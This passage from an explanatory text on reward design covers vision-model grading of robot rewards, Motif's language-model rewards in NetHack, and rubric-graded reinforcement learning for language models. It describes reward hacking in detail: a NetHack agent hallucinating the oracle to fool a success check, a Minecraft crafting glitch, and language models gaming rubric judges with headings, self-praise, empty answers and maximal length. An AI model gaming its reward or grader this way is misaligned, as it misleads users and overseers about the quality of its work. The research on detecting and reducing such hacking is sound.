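Methods such as RDA and ERA-U avoid the faults of the reference reward because they never use it. They depend on what a vision model can detect in a video, and in BIRD the model receives only 20 still frames per run. In a run of 1,000 steps, that is one frame every 50 steps, so a brief, violent contact can fall between two frames. Even a frame that captures the contact doesn't show its force. Speed is also hard to judge from stills, particularly if the robot moves awkwardly.

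The camera angle can also hide the outcome. In the BIRD study, the vision model scored clips in which the relevant part of the scene was out of view. After people noticed the problem, the researchers refilmed those clips from another angle. ERA-U gives the vision model numbers from the simulator along with the frames, which should help with force and speed if the numbers include them.

The vision model was also least accurate on the best agents. The human ratings differed from the benchmark score by about 0.23 on average, whether the agent was good or bad. The vision model's ratings were about as close for weak and middling agents, but for high-scoring ones the difference grew to about 0.42. The search therefore gets worse at identifying the better reward as the agents improve, which may limit how good they can get. But the benchmark score is a flawed standard for the humanoids, so some of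 the disagreement may come from errors in the score rather than in the vision model's ratings.

### A description and a score

With Eureka, the designer no longer has to know how to do a task. The fitness function for opening a cabinet checks only whether the door or drawer has moved past a certain point. GPT-4 supplied the steps of approaching the handle, closing the gripper on it and pulling. For most of the 29 tasks, the designers needed only a description, such a test and a simulator whose code exposes the relevant quantities.

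The task description is easy to get wrong. In the two-handed tasks, the official description of DoorOpenInward asks for an open door to be closed, but its fitness function requires the door handles to be far apart, as they are when the door is open. The BIRD researchers also found inaccurate descriptions. A search that selects by fitness may recover from such a mistake, because rewards for closing the door will score badly on fitness, but a search that uses a vision model to compare the video with the description has no such correction.

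The score has to cover everything the designer cares about. "Run as fast as possible" and a measure of distance covered both leave out the gait, and the squat jumps were noticed only because a person watched the video. Watching the care robot would not have revealed that the force was 3 kN. The simulator calculates contact forces, so a designer could easily include a limit in the score, but would first have to anticipate that the robot might crush the patient's arm.

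## Motif: a NetHack reward learned from a language model's preferences

Eureka's rewards are programs, so they can use only what a simulator exposes as numbers, such as positions and forces. In some environments, the important events appear as text. NetHack, a computer game from 1987, reports them in short messages like "You find a hidden door." or "You kill the newt!" In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) had a language model compare pairs of these messages, fitted a reward to its choices and trained an agent on that reward. The agent achieved a higher game score than one trained on the score itself. On another task, an agent trained partly on this reward succeeded by making its character hallucinate.

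In NetHack, the player explores a dungeon of about 50 levels, looking for an amulet at the bottom. The game generates a new dungeon every time, so an agent can't memorise a route, and a player who dies has to start again from the top. Novelty bonuses such as random network distillation, which worked well in Montezuma's Revenge, helped little in NetHack because there is too much to explore and most of what is new is of no use.

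A language model trained on a lot of text about NetHack can recognize that finding a hidden door is good, but it is much worse at playing the game. When Klissarov and colleagues used one to choose the agent's moves, it made no progress. Motif therefore uses the language model only to judge events and trains the agent to play with reinforcement learning.

### Half a million comparisons

In Motif, a language model first compares messages, then a small network learns a reward from the comparisons, and finally an agent trains on that reward.

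To collect messages, the researchers trained a standard agent on the game score for a billion steps and saved 100 episodes every 100 million steps. They did this ten times, which gave them about 10 million observations. They then drew 500,000 pairs of these observations at random. Between 10% and 20% of the game's screens contain a message.

The preferences came from the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, a language model from Meta. The prompt asked it to summarise its knowledge of NetHack, analyse the two messages and choose the one more likely to lead to progress, or neither. One sentence in the prompt advised it to prefer players who maximise the score, for instance by killing monsters, collecting gold or going downstairs. The prompt did not include the map or the agent's moves.

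In one case, the language model had to compare "There is a staircase up here. You see here an orcish helm." with "It's solid stone." It sensibly chose the first, but explained that the staircase might lead deeper into the dungeon, although a staircase up leads the other way. As with GPT-4's mistaken comments on its reward code, the explanation has no effect on training, which uses only the choice.

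### From choices to numbers

The second phase uses the *Bradley–Terry model*, a formula from 1952 for turning paired comparisons into scores. A reward model, here a small neural network, reads a message and outputs a number $r$. For two messages with rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$, the formula gives the probability that the judge prefers the first:

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}}.$$

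Suppose the network currently gives "You find a hidden door." a reward of 2 and "It's a wall." a reward of 0.5. Then

$$P = \frac{e^{2}}{e^{2} + e^{0.5}} = \frac{7.39}{7.39 + 1.65} \approx 0.82.$$

Training adjusts the network to make Llama 2's choices more probable. The penalty for each pair is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave to Llama 2's choice. If Llama 2 chose the hidden door, the penalty is $-\ln 0.82 \approx 0.20$, and the network changes little. If it chose the wall, the penalty is $-\ln 0.18 \approx 1.70$, and training pulls the two rewards strongly towards each other. If it chose neither, the penalty is the average of these two, which is smallest when the messages have equal rewards.

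Llama 2 only compares messages in pairs, but a message that appears in many pairs gets a definite place on a common scale. The scale's zero point is arbitrary, because adding 10 to every reward would leave the probabilities unchanged. The researchers therefore subtracted the average reward and divided by the standard deviation. The finished network can also score messages that Llama 2 never compared, and it is fast enough to use at every step of training, whereas calling Llama 2 each time would take far too long.

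### Less for each repetition

Before training the agent, the researchers changed the reward to

$$r_{\text{int}} = \begin{cases} r / N^3 & \text{if } r \ge \epsilon, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $N$ is the number of times the message has appeared in the current episode, and the threshold $\epsilon$ is the median reward.

If a message has a reward of 1.2, its first appearance gives 1.2, its second $1.2/8 = 0.15$ and its third $1.2/27 \approx 0.04$. However often it appears, the total never exceeds about 1.2 times the first reward. The bonuses in Montezuma's Revenge also fell with each visit, but much more slowly, because they were divided by the square root of the count.

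This division was essential because Llama 2's choices favoured dealing with armour and weapons, as a good player would, but the score task gave the agent no actions for using them. Without the counts, the agent got stuck in endless loops, trying to do things it could not do. A version that kept the counts but gave every message the same reward was not competitive with Motif.

The threshold removes much of the noise in Llama 2's judgements, but it also removes the penalties for low-ranked messages. For example, messages about kicking the player's kitten were among the lowest-ranked, but they earn 0.

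### Outscoring an agent trained on the score

In the third phase, the agent learned with PPO, either from the Motif reward alone or from a weighted sum of the Motif and task rewards. On the score task, agents trained on the Motif reward alone scored higher than agents trained on the game score alone, and agents trained on both scored higher still.

This seems to be because Llama 2 preferred events that lead to something good later. "The door opens." was one of the messages it preferred most, although opening a door earns no points. The agent therefore received an immediate reward for a step whose benefit might come much later. Klissarov and colleagues compare this to a value function, which Ng and colleagues had recommended as a shaping potential. But Motif adds its reward directly, so the best policy is not guaranteed to stay the same.

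The two rewards also produced different styles of play. The agent trained on the score hurried deeper into the dungeon, where monsters are more dangerous, before it was strong enough to fight them. The agent trained only on the Motif reward killed more monsters, gained more experience and lived longer. It killed its own pet in 33% of games (±25 percentage points), compared with 99% for the agent trained on the score, which gains points by killing the pet.

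Motif beat the score without giving it to the agent during training, but it did use the score indirectly. The messages came from agents that had trained on the score, and the prompt listed ways to raise it. The Motif reward still worked well without this one sentence of advice in the prompt, although including it improved the reward significantly. The quality of the earlier agents also mattered little. Performance barely fell when the researchers discarded all messages from episodes with more than 700 points, and collapsed only when a few tens of thousands of pairs remained.

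Motif also helped on tasks with sparse rewards. When the task rewarded only reaching the third or fourth level of the dungeon, agents trained with the task reward alone or with random network distillation never succeeded, while Motif agents made substantial progress. On the easier task of reaching the second level, random network distillation eventually did better than Motif.

### A larger judge and a different prompt

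The researchers repeated the task of reaching the third level with the smaller 7 and 13 billion parameter versions of Llama 2. The agent succeeded more often when the language model judging the game was larger. Model size may no longer matter much for judgements this simple. In *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback*, Zheng, Henaff and colleagues (2024) reran Motif with the newer Llama 3.1 and found no significant difference between models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on the two tasks they tried.

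The advice in the prompt affected what the agent did. Compared with a prompt without advice, a request to prefer players who maximise their gold led to 106% more gold, and a request to prefer combat led to 150% more kills. A request to go down the dungeon had a smaller effect, with 17% more descents. The request for combat also had a probably unwanted side effect. "Really attack the little dog?" was among the messages that rose most in the ranking, because attacking a pet is also combat.

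Besides these deliberate changes of meaning, the researchers wrote a prompt meant to make the same request in slightly different words. They called the texts "messages" instead of "descriptions", asked which was more likely to show "improvement" and told the model to comment on its uncertainty. The rewording made no significant difference on the score task, but it changed what the agent learned on the task of finding the oracle.

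### How the agent "found" the oracle

The oracle is a character who lives somewhere on levels five to nine of the dungeon. The agent gets a reward of 50 for standing next to her and nothing otherwise. No earlier method had made meaningful progress on this task without human demonstrations. Agents trained on the task reward alone, or with a novelty bonus added, learned nothing useful. With the Motif reward added, the agent succeeded in about 30% of episodes.

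When the researchers watched it play, they found that it almost never left the first level. It had learned the following routine:

1. It survives for thousands of steps on the first level until it meets a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen.
2. It kills the mold and eats the corpse, and begins to hallucinate. In this state, the game displays every monster as some other, randomly chosen character.
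3. It finds another monster and, instead of fighting as usual, stays next to it without attacking.
4. The monster's appearance keeps changing until it happens to look like the oracle. The program that checks for success looks only at the symbol displayed next to the agent, so it declares the task complete.

In a discussion of D'Oro's post *wireheading and misalignment by composition on nethack*, a reader who knew the game doubted that this could work so often. With about 385 types of monster, the agent would have to stand next to one for around 137 turns to have a 30% chance of seeing the oracle:

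$$1 - \left(\tfrac{384}{385}\right)^{137} \approx 0.30.$$

A character on the first level would probably not survive that. One of the two lead researchers investigated and found that pressing Enter changed the monster's hallucinated appearance without using any game time, so the agent could stand beside the monster and press Enter repeatedly without giving it a chance to attack.

*Wireheading*, the word in the post's title, means interfering with the source of one's own reward instead of doing what the reward is meant to encourage. The agent altered the display that the program that checked for success relied on, but not the program itself.

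### Misalignment by composition

Klissarov and colleagues call it *misalignment by composition* when two rewards each lead to acceptable behaviour if an agent trains on them separately, but to unwanted behaviour if it trains on their sum. They suspect this could also happen in chat models, whose training often combines several rewards.

The results on the oracle task make it possible to test this explanation:

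| Training reward | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| Task reward only | Never found the oracle |
| Motif reward only | Played sensibly, never found the oracle |
| Both, original prompt | Hallucinated the oracle |
| Both, reworded prompt | Went down the dungeon to look for the oracle |
| Both, original prompt, corrected check | Found the real oracle, but succeeded less often |

The fault was already in the task reward, which seems misaligned. Its check could not distinguish the oracle from a monster that looked like her, so any agent that learned to hallucinate would have earned 50. The agent trained on the task reward alone behaved acceptably only because it was not skilled enough to earn any reward.

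The Motif reward taught the agent the skill it lacked, which was to fight and survive long enough to meet a yellow mold and kill it. Llama 2's preferences may also have helped more specifically, since two of the messages it preferred most were offers to eat a corpse. Once the agent had found the trick by chance, the task reward far outweighed the message rewards. The researchers multiplied the 50 for the oracle by 10 and the message rewards by 0.1, so one hallucinated oracle was worth 500, and a message with a reward of 1.2 was worth only 0.12.

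An agent can also acquire the skill for this kind of exploit through imitation, without a second reward. Dharna and colleagues describe a Minecraft agent that OpenAI first trained to imitate videos of human players and then rewarded for obtaining items. By clicking on a recipe and closing the inventory at the right moment, it could make a useless item appear without crafting it and still be rewarded. An agent that had also been trained specifically to imitate the first few minutes of play did not adopt the exploit, much as the reworded prompt kept the NetHack agent from hallucinating.

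So the faulty check made the exploit possible but did not guarantee it, because an agent with the reworded prompt faced the same check and learned the intended behaviour. The preferences influenced which solution the agent found first. "Misalignment by composition" is still a useful warning, since testing each reward separately would not have revealed the problem. But Dharna and colleagues draw a more general lesson from the case, which is that a more capable agent risks finding faults that weaker ones never reached. They advise against ever assuming that an environment is free of them.

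The researchers corrected the check in a new version of the task, *oracle-sober*, which counts success only if the agent isn't hallucinating. Motif still solved it, so its success on the original task did not depend entirely on the trick. Its success rate was lower, which is consistent with the real oracle being harder to reach.

### A separate reward for each skill

A single reward for "progress" is too coarse for a game with so many things to do. In *MaestroMotif*, Klissarov, Henaff and colleagues (2024) described five skills in words and used Motif to learn a reward for each. The skills were exploring the current level, going down, going up, trading with shopkeepers and using altars to identify cursed items. A language model also wrote code that decided when each skill could start and stop, and in what order to practise them. To carry out a new task, the model wrote another short program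 that switched between the trained skills, without further training.

The game's messages were not enough for this, because a message about an open door doesn't show whether the player is on the way up or down. The researchers therefore also gave the judge the player's dungeon level and experience level, and how these had changed over the last 100 steps. Without these numbers, performance dropped to almost 30% of what it was with them.

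They also replaced the oracle task with one where the agent had to reach Delphi, the level where the oracle lives. The agent can't do this by hallucinating. The table shows success rates on this task and two other navigation tasks. The Motif agents trained on a reward made for each task, while the agents in the last column trained on the task reward and the game score.

| Destination | MaestroMotif | Motif | Task reward and score |
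|---|---|---|---|
| Gnomish Mines | 46% | 9% | 3.2% |
| Delphi | 29% | 2% | 0% |
| Minetown | 7.2% | 0% | 0% |

When the agent practised each skill in separate episodes, most of the skills failed to improve, because an agent that can't yet explore or climb stairs rarely meets a shopkeeper. When it practised them in the same episode, it learned the basic skills first and then used them to reach places where it could practise the rest.

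The skill descriptions reflect a good deal of human foresight. Under the trading description, the judge should prefer players who negotiate and sell, and players should not steal from stores. Under the exploring description, players should collect items but not drop them or change levels.

### Learning the reward during play

Zheng and colleagues point out that Motif has a circular requirement. It is meant for tasks where the reward is too sparse to learn from, but its messages came from agents that had already trained for a billion steps on a dense reward, the game score. Their own system, ONI, starts without any messages. While the agent plays, a language model on another computer judges some of the messages the agent encounters, and the reward improves along with the agent. The language model can't keep up with the game, so it judges at most about 0.04% of observations, but many messages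 recur, so one judgment can apply to many observations.

They compared three ways to turn the language model's judgements into rewards. The simplest stores each message that the model has labelled helpful and gives a reward of 1 whenever that message appears. The second trains a network to predict whether the model would label an unseen message helpful. The third ranks pairs of messages, as Motif does. All three divide the reward by the cube of the message's count.

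The network that predicts "helpful" or "unhelpful" matched Motif on every task except the oracle, where it still did well. Even the simple list came close. Ranking pairs of messages had no clear benefit, perhaps because the agents saw only the early part of the game, where there are few kinds of helpful message to tell apart. Ranking was also sensitive to how the researchers chose the pairs. When they kept only one copy of each message, the agent failed to learn. They suspect this was because the blank message, which appears constantly, was then only one of about 70,000 and was rarely compared with others.

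Zheng and colleagues knew about the hallucination trick but kept the original oracle task for completeness, so a higher success rate on that task is not necessarily a better result.

The researchers also tested a reward that involved no judgement. It measured how similar the words of a message were to the words of the goal, again divided by the cube of the count. On the standard tasks, this reward came close to Motif or matched it. The researchers also set two opposite goals, collecting gold without killing monsters and killing monsters without collecting gold. Because the two descriptions use much the same words, the word-matching reward produced nearly identical agents, while ONI produced one that mostly collected gold and one that mostly fought.

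### Captions and instructions

Motif did not require its designers to specify how much reward to give for finding a hidden door, but it needed text descriptions of events, which NetHack provides in its messages. In a game or a robot simulator without messages, someone has to produce captions and decide what they should mention. *SENSEI* (2025) avoids captions by having GPT-4 compare images and choose the more interesting one, but the designer then has to make sure that the important events are visible in the images.

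The preferences also have to come from a language model with knowledge of the domain. Llama 2 could generate a detailed description of NetHack, while an older model, FLAN-T5 XXL, labeled it a first-person shooter.

Someone also has to state the goal, unless the language model can infer it. Motif worked in NetHack without advice because Llama 2 could infer from the game's name what a player should be doing. *What Is Worth Representing?* (2026) tested the method without telling the language model the agent's mission. The model wrongly inferred that the task was to go somewhere, and the reward fitted to its choices predicted held-out preferences with 50.2% accuracy, no better than chance.

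Even a clearly stated goal can be worded in different ways. Neither of the two prompts in the oracle experiment mentions hallucination or the oracle, so a reader comparing them could not have told which one would lead the agent to the yellow mold.

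## Rubric-graded training: language models scoring language models

Motif used a language model to score events in a game. A language model can also score text written by another language model. Developers train on such scores when no program can check an answer, as with medical advice. The scoring model, called the judge, usually uses a rubric, which is a list of criteria for the specific question. In experiments from 2026, the judge's scores kept rising after a stronger judge's scores for the same answers had begun to fall.

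### Answers as actions

When a language model trains by reinforcement learning, the prompt is the state, the model's answer is the action and the score is the reward. The model is the policy, because it assigns a probability to every possible answer. An episode usually ends after one answer, so there are no later rewards to discount. Training makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less so, often with a penalty for differing too much from an earlier version of the model.

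A score of 0.6 may be excellent for a hard question and poor for an easy one, so the algorithm needs something to compare it with. PPO trains a second network to predict the expected score. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method, *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), in which the model answers the same prompt several times and the algorithm compares the answers with each other. If the scores are $r_1, \ldots, r_G$, the *advantage* of answer $i$ is

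$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}.$$

Suppose four answers score 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.224, so the advantages are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Training makes the first two answers more probable and the last two less probable. The values depend on the size of the group and, as *OR Else* (2026) notes, on the convention for the standard deviation. Dividing the sum of squared differences by three instead of four would lower the best answer's advantage to 1.16.

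If all four answers score the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt, as with the star-shaped network that no attempt solved. If a judge adds 0.2 to every score, the advantages don't change, because the mean also rises by 0.2. A successful answer has a larger advantage when success is rare. With scores of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the successful answer has an advantage of 1.73, but with scores of 1, 1, 1 and 0, each successful answer has an advantage of only 0.58.

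### From human comparisons to rubrics

At first, people compared pairs of answers, and developers fitted a reward model to their choices with the Bradley–Terry formula that Motif also uses. In Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022), people still chose the more helpful of two answers, but a language model guided by written principles chose the less harmful one. Anthropic then trained one preference model on both kinds of choice.

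A constitution of this kind applies the same principles to every prompt, but a question about a child's elbow needs criteria that a chemistry question does not. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes a constitution as a statement of what matters, written before anyone has seen the question, and a rubric as the version for a particular question.

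### When a program can check the answer

Some tasks can be scored without a language model to judge them. A program can check the answer to a maths problem that has a single numerical solution, or run tests on code that the model writes. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model with rewards for passing such checks and for using the right format. The model's accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics contest for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

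DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for this part of training because it had found them prone to reward hacking at large scale. It had no alternative for general questions, but it limited preference-based rewards to the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final stage after finding that more steps could lead to hacking.

*RLAR* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of reward on a mixture of maths, code, translation and chat. Before training, one model, Qwen3-8B, scored 32% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. After training, it scored 95% when an exact check supplied the maths reward and 92% when GPT-5 was the judge, but 0% with each of three trained reward models. Its results on harder maths problems rose in all three of those cases, so it had probably stopped giving its answers in the expected form rather than forgotten how to calculate. GPT-5 worked better than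 the exact check for a Llama model, which rose from 61% to 72% with GPT-5 but fell to 42% with the exact check.

An exact check needs a known answer that a program can read, and it doesn't assess how the model reached its answer. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes rubrics that penalise faulty steps in a mathematical argument even if the final answer is right. It also cites a project in which using exact checks for some questions and rubrics for others worked better than using either alone.

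### A weighted checklist

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, calculate the reward for an answer as the weighted share of the criteria that it meets:

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j},$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the judge accepts that the answer meets it and 0 otherwise. An exact check is the special case of a single criterion that a program can test. Their weights are 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one and 0.3 for an optional one. They give a weight of 0.9 to avoiding a typical mistake.

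For example, a question in one medical training set asks at what age children usually get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. Suppose the rubric has three criteria:

- The answer gives the usual range of 1 to 4 years (essential, 1.0).
- It notes that the injury becomes much less common after age 5 (important, 0.7).
- It links the risk to loose ligaments (optional, 0.3).

An answer that meets the first and third criteria has a reward of $(1.0 + 0.3)/2.0 = 0.65$. An answer that gives the wrong age range but meets the other two still has a reward of 0.5.

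The judge can instead read the whole rubric and give the answer a single rating from 1 to 10, which worked best overall in the experiments of Gunjal and colleagues. They had OpenAI models write 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 40,000 medical and science questions, then trained a model with 7 billion parameters on GPT-4o-mini's ratings. Compared with a model whose judge had no rubric, it scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with criteria written by doctors, and up to 7% higher on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The GPQA Diamond gain is more reliable because those questions have an answer key. GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench answers, so the model may partly have learned to produce answers that this judge rates highly.

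### Two judges, two trends

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, used a second judge that had no influence on training to distinguish answering well from pleasing the training judge. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical and science questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, they tested the model on held-out questions and had both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is a stronger model from another company, but it costs 20 times as much, so they did not use it for training.

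For the largest model on medical questions, both scores rose at first. Claude's score peaked at 31% around step 240 and was lower by step 600, while GPT-4o-mini's kept climbing to 72%. The gap between them grew from 29 to 44 percentage points. On science questions, Claude's score fell by about 22 points from its peak near step 200.

In nearly all the disagreements, GPT-4o-mini accepted something that Claude rejected. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model had found easy ways to meet criteria that recur across many rubrics, such as "well-organized", which a tidy bulleted list can satisfy whatever it contains. Some specific criteria are just as easy to exploit. The full rubric for nursemaid's elbow includes criteria for the exact phrase "ligament laxity" and for a section titled "Upper Age Limit". Late in training, the answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists,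 and every answer to a science question reached the length limit.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether a better training judge would prevent reward hacking. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters on medical and science rubrics, once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. They compared both judges with a panel of three leading models from different companies. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel on about 92% of criteria, and GPT-4o-mini on 83% in medicine and 76% in science.

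At regular points, the researchers took the criteria for which the model had just started to receive credit, and calculated the share that all three panel members said it did not meet:

| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

According to the panel, by the end of training with the weaker judge, the model's answers therefore did not meet most of the criteria for which it was newly rewarded. The stronger judge made about a seventh as many mistakes, of the same kinds. In 36% of all these mistakes, the judge accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion with several requirements. In 35%, it gave credit for something that the answer only implied or left out, and in 29% it accepted a related claim or a mention of the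 general topic.

### True quality, bias and noise

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, divide a judge's score $J$ into three parts:

$$J = r_{\text{true}} + B + \epsilon.$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the true quality of the answer, $B$ is the effect of the judge's biases and $\epsilon$ is random noise. Noise tends to average out over thousands of answers, and a bias that applies equally to every answer disappears when GRPO subtracts the mean. But training can exploit a bias that favours some answers over others. Reward hacking occurs when the average of $B$ rises during training while the average of $r_{\text{true}}$ stays level or falls.

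Nobody can observe these parts separately in an ordinary judge, so the researchers added known biases. One copy of a language model graded each answer by the rubric. Another checked for a particular feature and added 0.5 to the score if it found it. The features were certain words, phrases of blessing, a certain layout and praise of the answer itself. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on each bias separately, for two tasks. The table shows the step at which exploitation began and the model's score afterwards on a test of the same kind of task.

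| Feature that earned the bonus | Following instructions: start | Test score | Medical questions: start | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 31.7 | – | 42.8 |
| None (after training) | – | 33.3 | – | 47.4 |
| Certain words | Step 116 | 27.3 | Step 91 | 44.4 |
| Phrases of blessing | Not exploited | – | Step 68 | 43.2 |
| A certain layout | Step 301 | 27.3 | Not exploited | – |
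| Self-praise | Step 478 | 23.7 | Step 460 | 36.1 |

The model exploited a bias sooner if the feature it favored already tended to appear in good answers. In the first 60 steps, the odds of self-praise were only about half as high in successful answers as in unsuccessful ones, so learning to answer well initially discouraged it. But self-praise did the most damage once the model started exploiting it, and anyone who stopped monitoring at step 400 would have missed this.

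Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, used maths problems with known answers to study weaknesses that judges already had. Some judges accept certain kinds of empty answer as correct. A model can learn to give such an answer only if it sometimes produces one by chance and the judge accepts it, so the researchers multiplied these two rates. If one kind makes up 2% of a model's answers and the judge accepts 60% of them, the product is 1.2%. If another makes up 1% and the judge accepts 90%, the product is 0.9%, so the model should exploit the first kind before the second.

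This prediction was right in all 12 of the main runs where exploitation occurred, while the judge's acceptance rate alone identified the right kind in only 6. Exploitation happened only on hard problems, where an empty answer that the judge accepts is often the only one in its group with a reward and so gets a large advantage. The researchers had to include empty answers in the model's earlier training, because it almost never gave them on its own. When they didn't, they saw no exploitation within 300 steps.

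### Is the stronger judge right?

The evidence from Yang et al. and Mahmoud et al. depends on treating a stronger judge's opinion as a measure of quality, but the stronger judge may simply be stricter or dislike a style that the weaker one likes.

Yang and colleagues reply that a constant bias cannot produce a widening gap. Suppose the training judge always scores 20 points too high and the stronger judge always scores 5 points too low. An answer with a true quality of 50 then gets 70 and 45. If quality improves to 60, the scores are 80 and 55, and the gap is still 25 points. For one score to rise while the other falls, at least one judge's error must change as the answers change.

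This rules out mere strictness but not a dislike of a particular style. If Claude marks down bullet points regardless of content, the scores it gives will fall as the model uses more of them. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but point out that the model without their remedy did worst on criteria that require real content, such as taking a patient's circumstances into account or comparing findings. That fits a decline in quality better than a dislike of formatting. Mahmoud and colleagues checked their panel against medical and science experts, and found that its members agreed with the experts about as much as experts agree with each other. This supports the panel's judgement of single criteria, although the panel could still share some blind spots with the training judges.

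In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small models on school maths problems with known answers, using judges that could not see those answers. The judges accepted more and more of the models' solutions, but accuracy rose by no more than 4 percentage points in any of 12 pairings of model and judge. There was little to gain, since training on the correct answers raised accuracy by only 5.4 points for the larger model and by no detectable amount for the smaller. Even so, the rise in acceptance clearly did not reflect better mathematics.

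Answers that fool a weaker judge can also fool a stronger one. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes models trained on judges that reason before they grade. These models did well with a stronger reference judge by learning to write answers that mislead judges, and the same answers scored highly on a popular benchmark graded by a language model. So although a growing gap between two judges' scores is good evidence of reward hacking, the absence of a gap is weak evidence of quality.

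### Changing the checklist at every step

Yang and colleagues propose a remedy called *rubric dropout*, which leaves out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step and calculates the reward from the rest. It scores all answers to the same prompt with the same shortened rubric, so they remain comparable. A trick that satisfies one criterion adds nothing to the reward when that criterion is missing, while a generally good answer scores well on most selections of criteria.

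The table gives Claude's average score between steps 400 and 600 for the model with 8 billion parameters:

| Criteria left out | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 29.2% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 30.1% | 57.4% |

Dropout slows the decline but does not stop it. With half the criteria left out, Claude's score on science questions still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. Leaving out 60% of the medical criteria made the result slightly worse than using them all, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that matters.

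Rubrics often state the same requirement twice in different words. If the program leaves out each criterion with a probability of 0.5, both versions are missing only a quarter of the time, so Yang and colleagues also tried leaving out similar criteria together. This raised Claude's score by another 0.8 to 2.8 points.

Many of these differences are no larger than those between two runs of the same experiment. The researchers trained only one model for most settings. The exception was the 4-billion-parameter model on medical questions, where two runs with half the criteria left out scored 26.2% and 23.1%. The score without dropout was 23.2%, so one run gained three points and the other gained none. The larger model's seven-point gain on science questions is more convincing.

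The opposite approach, giving more weight to the criteria that best distinguish the current answers, scored 27.0% on medical questions, compared with 28.2% for the unchanged rubric. Yang and colleagues think this weighting may concentrate the reward on the criteria that the model is learning to exploit.

### Using two judges, or stopping early

Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, trained the same model on the same rubrics with five different judges. The model's HealthBench score rose from 0.257 to between 0.296 and 0.339, depending on the judge. Averaging the ratings of two judges gave 0.307, which was between their individual scores. The score rose more, to 0.347, when the program ignored the roughly 5% of answers on which the two judges disagreed most. It did this by giving each of these answers the average reward of its group, so that the answer's advantage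 was zero.

The best version also gave more weight to whichever judge was more confident, and scored 0.364. One of its two judges was GPT-4o-mini, which also graded the test, so part of that gain may come from fitting answers to GPT-4o-mini's scoring. On GPQA Diamond, which has an answer key, the best version scored 0.412 and the best single judge 0.406.

Liu and colleagues also found that several judges encouraged very long answers. After training with GPT-OSS-120B, the accurate judge in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, 97% of answers reached a limit of about 4,000 characters, up from 4% before. With GPT-4o-mini, a length penalty cut the average answer from 3,869 to 1,815 characters, and the score rose from 0.296 to 0.314.

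Another option is to stop training before the answers get worse, but the training judge's score can't be used to choose when. In all four main runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, that score was highest at or near the end. They propose a signal that needs no judge. The model writes answers with the rubric provided, and the program compares the probabilities the model assigns to those answers with and without the rubric. The two probabilities get closer as the model learns to follow the rubric without being given it. They were always closest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score was highest.

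*RubricArmor* (2026) takes a different approach and repairs defects in the rubrics before training begins.

### Complete answers that are worse

A judge that applies the rubric correctly can still reward a bad answer if the rubric leaves something out. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical model trained with the stronger judge to the same model before training. The panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without them. On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

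To explain the decline, the researchers examined the rubrics and found that 90.2% of the weight was on things an answer should contain, such as a fact, a warning or a heading. Only 8.6% was on avoiding faults or on whether claims were true. During training, the model satisfied more of the first kind of criteria (42.5%, up from 27.6%) and slightly fewer of the second. Answers became longer and contained more claims, including more false ones. This is a correlation, and the researchers did not test whether better-balanced criteria would have prevented the decline. The imbalance is still a plausible cause, because an answer that adds ten claims to satisfy three criteria loses little reward if some of the other seven claims are wrong.

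### The marks of a good answer

The designer of a rubric has to say how to recognise an ideal answer but does not need to write one. Someone who knows the subject still has to supply that knowledge. In one test by Gunjal and colleagues, a model scored 35.9% on HealthBench questions when another language model had written the training rubrics from reference answers, and 34.8% when people had written them. The score was 32.0% when the language model wrote the rubrics without reference answers, about the same as when a judge compared each answer with the reference without using a rubric.

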